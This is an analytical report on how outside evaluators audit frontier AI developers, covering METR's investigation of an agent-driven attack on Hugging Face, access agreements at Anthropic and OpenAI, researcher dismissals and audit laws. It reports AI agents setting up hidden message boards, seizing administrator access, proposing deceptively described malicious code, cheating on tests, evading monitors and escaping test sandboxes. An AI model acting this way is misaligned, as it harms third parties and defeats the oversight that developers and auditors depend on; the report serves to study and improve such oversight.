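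METR's researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers could check only some of it by hand, partly because a single message often made little sense without a lot of context. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made a draft figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

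The choice of model was also a problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

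Experiments had already found that model judges favour models similar to themselves, and here the judge and some of the models it was checking were copies of the same model. METR did not catch the judge lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed. A model from another company might have been less biased, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor's servers.

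This weakens the investigation's technical independence, although the researchers were otherwise careful with the data. They chose their own questions within the agreed scope and wrote their own instructions, but the auditee's model determined much of what they saw. Findings from simple counts and from transcripts that people read themselves depend least on the model, so they are more reliable than METR's impressions of why the agents acted as they did.

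### What the companies' own staff saw

Insiders often learned of problems first. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to an internal software repository on 26 June. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests and replaced the repository with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had left there for each other. OpenAI let experiments restart on 7 July. Agents were communicating again within about a day, and the attack began on 11 July.

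Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI's staff therefore had an early warning that no outsider could have had, but the company did not act effectively in time. Much the same happened at Boeing, though there is no sign that OpenAI's managers hid the problem from a regulator.

OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on METR's work, but METR did not see the report before publication and had not agreed to check it. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had later broken into the company's infrastructure, which was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

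That disclosure, which came from an insider, revealed a weakness in the evidence METR had gathered as an outsider. METR's copy of the message board dates from 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed much, but cannot rule it out.

Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had escaped from cybersecurity tests and got into the real systems of outside organisations. METR then began to investigate, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

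Insiders and outsiders sometimes find the same thing. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in its system card, the document that developers issue about a new model's abilities and risks, and said that its own staff had seen largely similar behavior in early versions and that it had since mostly fixed the problem. Anthropic might not have learned much from the outside test, but readers gained a second source for a serious finding.

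Outsiders have also corrected or added to the work of insiders. OpenAI asked outside experts to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, a model it planned to release for anyone to download and modify. The experts examined OpenAI's methods and results rather than repeating the work, which would have taken computing power and expertise that few outsiders have. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations.

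Deeper access during the monitoring pilot let METR's researchers qualify a judgment METR had made from outside. In June, METR had counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal agents as a reassuring sign because it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving. METR also acknowledged then that an ordinary test before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring. A few weeks later, the researchers in the pilot, who could read the code, found that agents could have evaded the monitor and that some of the agents' traffic was not eligible for monitoring at all.

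These cases roughly fit the division of labour that the industry and evaluators describe. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and that outsiders bring independent methods and fresh perspectives. Apollo Research accepts that outsiders cannot feasibly match developers' knowledge of their own training runs. It argues that outsiders can specialise in detecting scheming and use that expertise at several companies, as long as more than one company gives them access.

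### Would earlier access have caught the incidents?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught recent incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, because the problems arose much earlier in development. It gives three reasons for letting evaluators work inside companies:

- A model can cause serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it, often long before release.
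- Many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent.
- Models may recognise a test and change their behaviour.

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

The Hugging Face case mostly supports this. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, so a pre-release test would never have included it. The monitoring pilot supports the point about procedures, because nobody could have found the gap in coverage by talking to a model.

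A smaller share of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tested that model in June and found an unusual amount of cheating and a good deal of reasoning about the test itself. In July, agents using the same model joined an elaborate effort to cheat on another test. The June test did not predict an attack on another company, but it did find the tendency to cheat behind it, so "could not have caught" is too strong.

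It is also uncertain whether an embedded evaluator would have done better. OpenAI's own employees had more access than any outsider would get, yet they restarted the experiments. An evaluator who only watched might have seen the same warning signs and drawn the same conclusion. One with an agreed right to report concerns to the board or the public might have made more difference. Apollo also has a stake in this question because it wants to become an embedded evaluator. It has since agreed to a pilot at OpenAI, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes.

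The main reply to Apollo is that deeper access makes evaluators more dependent on the company. NPR describes the relationship as lopsided, with outside evaluators working without a uniform set of rules. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after the next incident. It acknowledged that this influenced some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

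Companies also want strict terms to protect their secrets. During the monitoring pilot, OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and kept their devices on its premises, according to The Straits Times. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that evaluators need secrecy too. If a developer learns the questions in an unpublished test, it could train its model to pass, and the test would lose its value. Evaluators may find it harder to keep those questions private when they work on the developer's computers.

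Across the four METR cases, more access did not always mean less freedom to publish. The contracted test in June gave METR fairly shallow access, yet OpenAI had the right to approve the whole post. The Frontier Risk Report involved more private information, and no company could veto it. But among the three deeper investigations, the one that gave outsiders OpenAI's code also left them least able to tell the public what they found. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

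### The companies that let outsiders in

None of these reports can show how common such problems are. A company that agrees to an investigation is probably more confident or more careful than one that refuses, which would make the industry look safer than it is. But investigators went to OpenAI partly because something had gone badly wrong there, which would make the industry look worse than it is. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger.

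The reports are also a poor basis for comparing insiders with outsiders. The outsiders used records the company had collected, worked on questions it had agreed to, and often heard about the important events from its staff. Finding out which group misses more would require a test with planted faults, like those described earlier.

The four METR cases are also not independent of each other. Redwood staff joined two of them, and all four relied on METR's methods, contacts and assumptions. If METR tends to overlook a certain kind of problem, such as one that its AI assistants also tend to miss, its reports on all four companies could leave it out.

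## What developers and evaluators agreed in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly. The first step of his plan was to bring independent evaluators inside the companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By mid-November both companies had reached agreements with evaluators, on very different terms.

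The pledges mattered because they went beyond testing models. Amodei said evaluators would also verify that Anthropic follows its own safety commitments, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Nobody can check that by prompting a model. An employee can read old discussions, ask a colleague why the company dropped a test, and find problems that nobody thought to include in an evaluator's brief.

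Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outside observer does, so regulators station examiners inside it. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main flaw is that a regulator chooses a bank's examiners and the bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic chose its own evaluator and volunteered to be examined. Bank examiners also usually keep their findings confidential, because the regulator can act on them. An AI evaluator has no regulator to act on its findings, so it depends much more on being free to publish them.

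### Six METR researchers at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information (such as confidential exchanges with lawyers) and the models' architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share other information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model doesn't act as its developer intends.

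METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it defined in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that these include the three categories of information that METR cannot see. A finding that Anthropic had skipped one of its own safety tests would not obviously fall into any of these categories.

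METR may also publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a clear improvement on the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, in which the researchers could not disclose redactions on their own. If METR objects to a redaction, readers at least know to place less trust in the remaining text.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is building a system with three tiers:

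- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.
- Those in the third have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

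Starting an untested evaluator on a small job is reasonable. But if Anthropic decides who moves up, an evaluator in a lower tier has a reason not to annoy it, much like an accountant who hopes for another year's contract.

Anthropic says evaluators of the most advanced models need four things: expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes knowing how an evaluation can go wrong, for example because a model only pretends to be aligned. Independence means holding no shares in the developer and not depending on it for money or operations. Anthropic's own first-tier evaluators do not meet the publishing requirement, because they need the company's approval to publish.

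Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open, according to CNA.

### What METR asked for

METR published its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be transparent about redactions and limits on access. Each request addresses a way a company could weaken an honest evaluation. Employees may say less if their manager is in the room. A company that can delay a report may hold it back until it has replaced the model. Readers who don't know what an evaluator was unable to see may assume it saw everything.

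METR also wanted evaluators to be able to run experiments on unreleased models. Ideally, they would have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code, according to Mother Jones. METR proposed assessing alignment through a broad survey of a developer's models to find out how badly its AI agents could plausibly behave. It also asked to analyse incidents inside the companies, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example.

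### Four assessments at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length.

Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion. This is close to the question of whether a model sabotages its work, and Apollo has divided it into four claims:

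1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this review is narrower than the one METR proposed. The two had a preliminary agreement on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but had not settled its scope.

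Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI uses in post-training, the later stages of a model's training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire will study the models' internal workings during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

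The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, says outside assessments can check whether the developer's own tests were sound, test the model with different methods, or add expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Transluce's task is mainly the first kind, Apollo's and METR's are mainly the second, and Goodfire's is mostly the third, which the Forum describes as less about evaluating safety claims. Goodfire's help may benefit OpenAI a great deal, but the public should not count it as a fourth independent verdict.

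None of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's primary function. California sued OpenAI the same week. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR had asked to study internal incidents, which would have included events like these, but its agreed assessment focuses on a single training run.

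### Who may talk to the assessors

OpenAI's rules on conversations with staff have drawn the most criticism. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

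Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in these conversations if OpenAI formally attests that it is true, or if Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee says that OpenAI switched off part of its monitoring for a week, Apollo could use the monitoring records to establish this. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

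The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken and an assessor should not publish rumours. But it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. Apollo can report a refusal, which helps, though readers could not tell whether OpenAI had refused to confirm a false rumour or a serious failure.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list and can request statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

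Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired some weeks earlier, thought Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He argued that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors have an employee's access, rather than being hired for a specific job. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. He had asked colleagues why they were having such conversations when Altman had already committed publicly.

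OpenAI has argued that outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one expects. The approved list weakens this protection. If OpenAI's managers and researchers share a blind spot, even managers with nothing to hide will probably approve people who have it too.

### The terms side by side

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
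| Selection | Anthropic chooses the evaluator | OpenAI chooses the organisations and in many cases approves individual team members |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A defined task for each assessor; METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, depending on the task; no Slack |
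| Interviews | Staff may share information as with a colleague, outside the withheld categories | Apollo: approved staff, and others once OpenAI is involved. Transluce: approved researchers |
| Payment | METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but companies give it access and computing | The same for METR; OpenAI supplies computing to Apollo and Transluce |
| Equity | Anthropic's standard rules out shares in the company | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
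| Publication | No approval needed | After OpenAI's redactions; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |
| Length and ending | Voluntary; no end date reported | Voluntary; four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |

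Neither arrangement meets all five conditions for objective evidence set out earlier. METR comes closest to having no stake because it takes no fee, but it would like to keep its access. Goodfire has the largest stake, because a company that might one day buy an assessor can affect the assessor's value in ways unrelated to this contract.

The two companies differ most in how far the verifier can choose its own method and sample. At Anthropic, METR can follow a problem from a model's behaviour to the decisions behind it. At OpenAI, it can choose what to look for in one training run, but a good result would not show whether the other runs had problems. That run is OpenAI's largest, so OpenAI does not seem to have picked an unimportant one. Other runs matter too, since an internal research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack.

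Under either arrangement, outsiders cannot repeat the work without the same permission. OpenAI's arrangement may have an advantage because Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour that arose in training, with different staff and probably different methods. If OpenAI lets both examine the same run and they separately reach the same conclusion, that would be better evidence than either could provide alone. Anthropic has only one evaluator in its top tier, METR, so nobody with equal access can check METR's work.

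Anthropic gives evaluators much more freedom to publish than OpenAI does. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence behind the finding. A reader could then learn that Apollo found a flaw in the monitoring but not how serious it was.

Both arrangements do better on disclosing the limits of the evaluations. METR can comment on Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess.

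### Why developers hold things back

Developers limit access mainly because evaluators need to see the information that would be most useful to a thief. Details of training methods or computing power would help competitors, and a full description of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that evaluators may be unable to replicate a developer's tests exactly if the tests rely on sensitive intellectual property or on systems the developer cannot share securely. It also says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. The Forum speaks for the companies that want the limits, but evaluators have had security problems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models through METR's account, and METR later found that someone had systematically probed its systems. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no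 sensitive information in either case.

Anthropic says it withholds model architecture because it is particularly worried about evaluators who work for several companies, according to Clubic. However, it says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. Anthropic also keeps the six METR researchers separate from the rest of METR, so that even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people at METR who can catch the team's mistakes.

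Anthropic can justify withholding some of the three categories more easily than others. Customers never agreed to let METR read their data, and METR can probably assess most risks without it. Legal privilege protects a company's ability to get frank advice, but a company could abuse it by having lawyers run every incident investigation. Architecture matters more for safety than it might seem. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the written reasoning would catch less, and an evaluator unaware of the design might not find out why.

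Security only partly explains OpenAI's tighter terms, since Anthropic has similar secrets and gave METR much more access. OpenAI does face a higher risk of a leak because it has four outside organisations to manage, while Anthropic has only METR at that level. But OpenAI could have given one of the four broad access and kept the other three on narrow tasks, much as Anthropic has done with its tiers.

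### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator who is allowed to interview employees still needs them to be willing to talk. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI actually fired him for spending months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he took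 this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' public letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. It also repeated its commitment to embedded assessors. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company did not say which information was involved. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which account is right.

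The dismissals could discourage other employees from working with outside evaluators, whichever account is true. If OpenAI fired the three for working too closely with evaluators, their colleagues have reason to fear the same. If the three did break the rules, their colleagues know that talking to outsiders can get them fired but have no public explanation of what is forbidden, so cautious employees will avoid even contact that is allowed. Wang made a similar argument when she warned that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

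Suppose that ten employees know about a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, and that each would mention it to an assessor with a probability of 20%. Fear of being fired might halve that figure, and the approved list might include only two of the ten. If they decide separately, the chance that the assessor hears about the gap is:

| | Assessor can talk to all ten | Assessor can talk to two |
|---|---|---|
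| Each would mention it with probability 20% | 89% | 36% |
| Each would mention it with probability 10% | 65% | 19% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how restricting interviews and frightening employees do more damage together than either does alone. An approved list could also make employees less afraid. An employee whom OpenAI has formally told to talk to Apollo has some protection if later accused of saying too much, especially if the permission is in writing. Korbak said that nobody put the reasons for his dismissal in writing. A written rule on what staff may share with evaluators would protect both the staff and the company's secrets.

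### How independent is METR?

METR has a role at both companies, so its independence matters more than any other evaluator's. Its finances are the easiest part of that independence to defend, since it takes no fees from developers. It relies on donations and, according to its Every.org fundraising page, cannot accept money given by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The roughly $400,000 of free computing it used in the Hugging Face investigation is about 0.6% of that sum, so METR could have afforded to buy it. But METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which it cannot buy. Companies were partners in 19 of the 22 risk assessments listed on METR's *Featured Research* page. The other three covered the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could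 download.

METR has disclosed social ties to AI company staff. These are harder to measure, and embedding six people at Anthropic will probably create more. The experiments on paid judges suggest that people badly underestimate how much their role affects their judgment, so METR could be biased even if it sincerely believes it is impartial. In its conflict of interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports.

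METR's record is some evidence that needing access from developers has not stopped it from criticizing them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of AI models doing AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later. This is only one case, and Anthropic may have found criticism of its reasoning easier to accept than a report that threatened the release of a profitable model.

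Staffing is a more practical problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its internal documents. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he compares them unfavourably with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. METR could have AI agents do more of the reading, but the agents it used in the Hugging Face investigation sometimes missed data or misunderstood what they read.

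The biggest difference from bank supervision is that Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement. But it has announced METR's presence publicly, so it could not withdraw as quietly as companies could from METR's Frontier Risk Report. It would also struggle to find a replacement, because so few organisations can do this work. The threat of removal would be much weaker if METR had a guaranteed right to publish what it had already learned, including that Anthropic had asked it to leave, but CNA does not report any such guarantee.

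## Laws, standards and ways of paying auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access voluntarily, and either company could withdraw it. A law can require access, but it also has to define who counts as an independent auditor, and lawmakers have done this in quite different ways.

### Five sets of rules

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 these companies must hire a third party every year to check their compliance with the law's main section, which requires them to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

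California approved two related laws in September 2026. SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in judging AI risks. AB 1405 (reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) requires firms that audit compliance with state law on AI systems to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require independent audits either.

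Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These audits cover matters such as illegal content rather than AI models as such, but Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the Illinois audits as part of the same trend. The EU also has a voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories generally agree to have independent outsiders test the models that pose the most serious risks.

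| Rule | Forbidden ties | Who chooses and pays | Access | Publication | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A financial interest in the other party, in either direction; pay that depends on the result | The developer | All materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | No body named |
| California SB 813 | Operational or management dependence; pay that depends on the result | The assessed company may pay market rates | Not specified | Yearly report to the state on methods and funding | A state agency, which can suspend or end a designation |
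| California AB 1405 | Any interest likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work | Left open; a reasonable fee is allowed | Not specified, but the auditor must list gaps | Report goes to the auditee | The same agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |
| EU Digital Services Act | Related consulting in the 12 months before or after; more than ten years in a row; pay that depends on the result | The platform | Data, premises and answers to questions | Public version within three months; regulators get the full one | No licensing, but the European Commission can demand information from auditors |
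| EU code of practice | Dependence on the developer or control by it | The developer appoints | Adequate access, information and time | No general duty to publish the evaluator's report | No licensing |

The White House accord that six AI and chip executives signed in September 2026 is weaker than any of these because nobody can enforce it in court. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator, but a company that hired a friendly auditor would risk only embarrassment.

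### Gaps in the rules

All the rules in the table leave the choice of auditor to the audited company. Three of them ban pay that depends on the result, which stops the most direct kind of pressure. But an auditor on a flat fee may still want next year's contract, and an Illinois developer that dislikes one report is free to hire a different auditor for the next. EU law on financial audits partly addresses this problem by letting a company dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a disagreement over the accounts.

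Illinois also has a narrow list of forbidden ties, which does not expressly stop a firm from designing a developer's safeguards against sabotage and then auditing them. California's AB 1405 expressly prohibits this, and the Digital Services Act bans similar consulting for a year before and a year after the audit. The Illinois requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" might also rule it out, but AI safety has no settled set of such standards.

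Illinois law gives auditors a fairly strong right to see documents, since they get unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The law doesn't explicitly give auditors a right to interview staff, whereas platforms in the EU must answer their auditors' questions.

Illinois protects safety employees who report serious dangers or violations to the state, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside auditors among the recipients. An employee who told an auditor about a gap in monitoring might therefore have less protection than one who told the attorney general. This omission could matter a good deal, given the dismissals at OpenAI.

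The scope of the Illinois audit is a bigger limitation. The developer writes its own safety plan, and the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that requires the plan. The plan must cover certain subjects, including models that get around oversight, but the law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. A developer could pass by faithfully running a weak test for sabotage. This is the kind of audit Michael Power worried about, although the Illinois auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

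The technology trade group TechNet has objected from the other side. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, a TechNet representative complained that the law would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations". Both objections have some merit. Checking whether a company followed its own plan takes less judgment than deciding whether the plan is good enough, but it gives the public less information.

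State officials may not learn much more than the public. DLA Piper notes that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. But the law exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom of information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, which would at least preserve it for a later investigation or lawsuit.

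Illinois does not license the auditors. When the bill was in committee, state senator John Curran said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators then added requirements, and the final law calls for demonstrated competence and experience working with experts on frontier AI safety. But its penalties apply to the developer, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation (0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered) and $3 million for a repeat.

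California has gone further in checking auditors. Its agency can investigate complaints and remove a firm from the register, and auditors must keep their evidence for ten years. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

A licensed accounting firm that follows its profession's standards automatically meets AB 1405's independence rules, and the accountancy board handles complaints against it. Those standards are strict about financial ties, but accountants did not write them to guard against AI sabotage.

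California will supervise auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Illinois will require audits, but no state body has approved the firms that will do them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would combine the two approaches. The Commerce Department would license verifiers, make them disclose their funding, and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence from the AI industry.

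Under the bill, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the safeguards were adequate and would have access to unredacted material at any time. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the verifier would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The developer would still choose its verifier, and the bill would override state rules such as those in Illinois.

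### New York City's earlier attempt

New York City had already required audits of a simpler kind of AI. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

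For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these summaries on 391 employers' websites. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices the law requires employers to give applicants.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that got a bad audit result could decide that the law did not apply after all and post nothing. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

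City officials did little to check whether companies were complying with the law. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The city had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Job applicants were unlikely to complain because they often did not know an employer was using the software.

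Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone will be able to compare the list with the audits on the companies' websites. Few companies train such large models, so one missing from the list would be easy to notice. But a published audit can still be poor, and New York's experience suggests that a state will not discover poor audits if it waits for complaints.

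### Voluntary standards

Evaluators have also tried to set terms themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, wrote AEF-1 as a minimum standard for independence, access and transparency. A small evaluator can cite it when a developer offers poor terms, but the standard depends on evaluators being willing to refuse work. SecureBio follows AEF-1, yet it agreed to test OpenAI's Astra for much less time than the standard suggests.

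Brundage and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is that readers can't easily tell a quick test from a deep investigation when both carry the name "audit". Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best of current practice |
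| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor checking the claim that a model does not sabotage its work might find that the model behaved well in tests, but could not rule out that the developer had supplied a different version or left out an incident. An AAL-2 auditor could look for the incident in internal records, but would still have to assume that nobody had doctored all of them. METR had to make a similar assumption about OpenAI's records in the Hugging Face investigation.

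The auditor could rule out serious deception only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues think reaching that level will take new technology as well as better access, and they recommend research and early trials. The levels are useful even before then, because an auditor that labelled its work AAL-1 would tell readers not to treat it as proof of the company's honesty.

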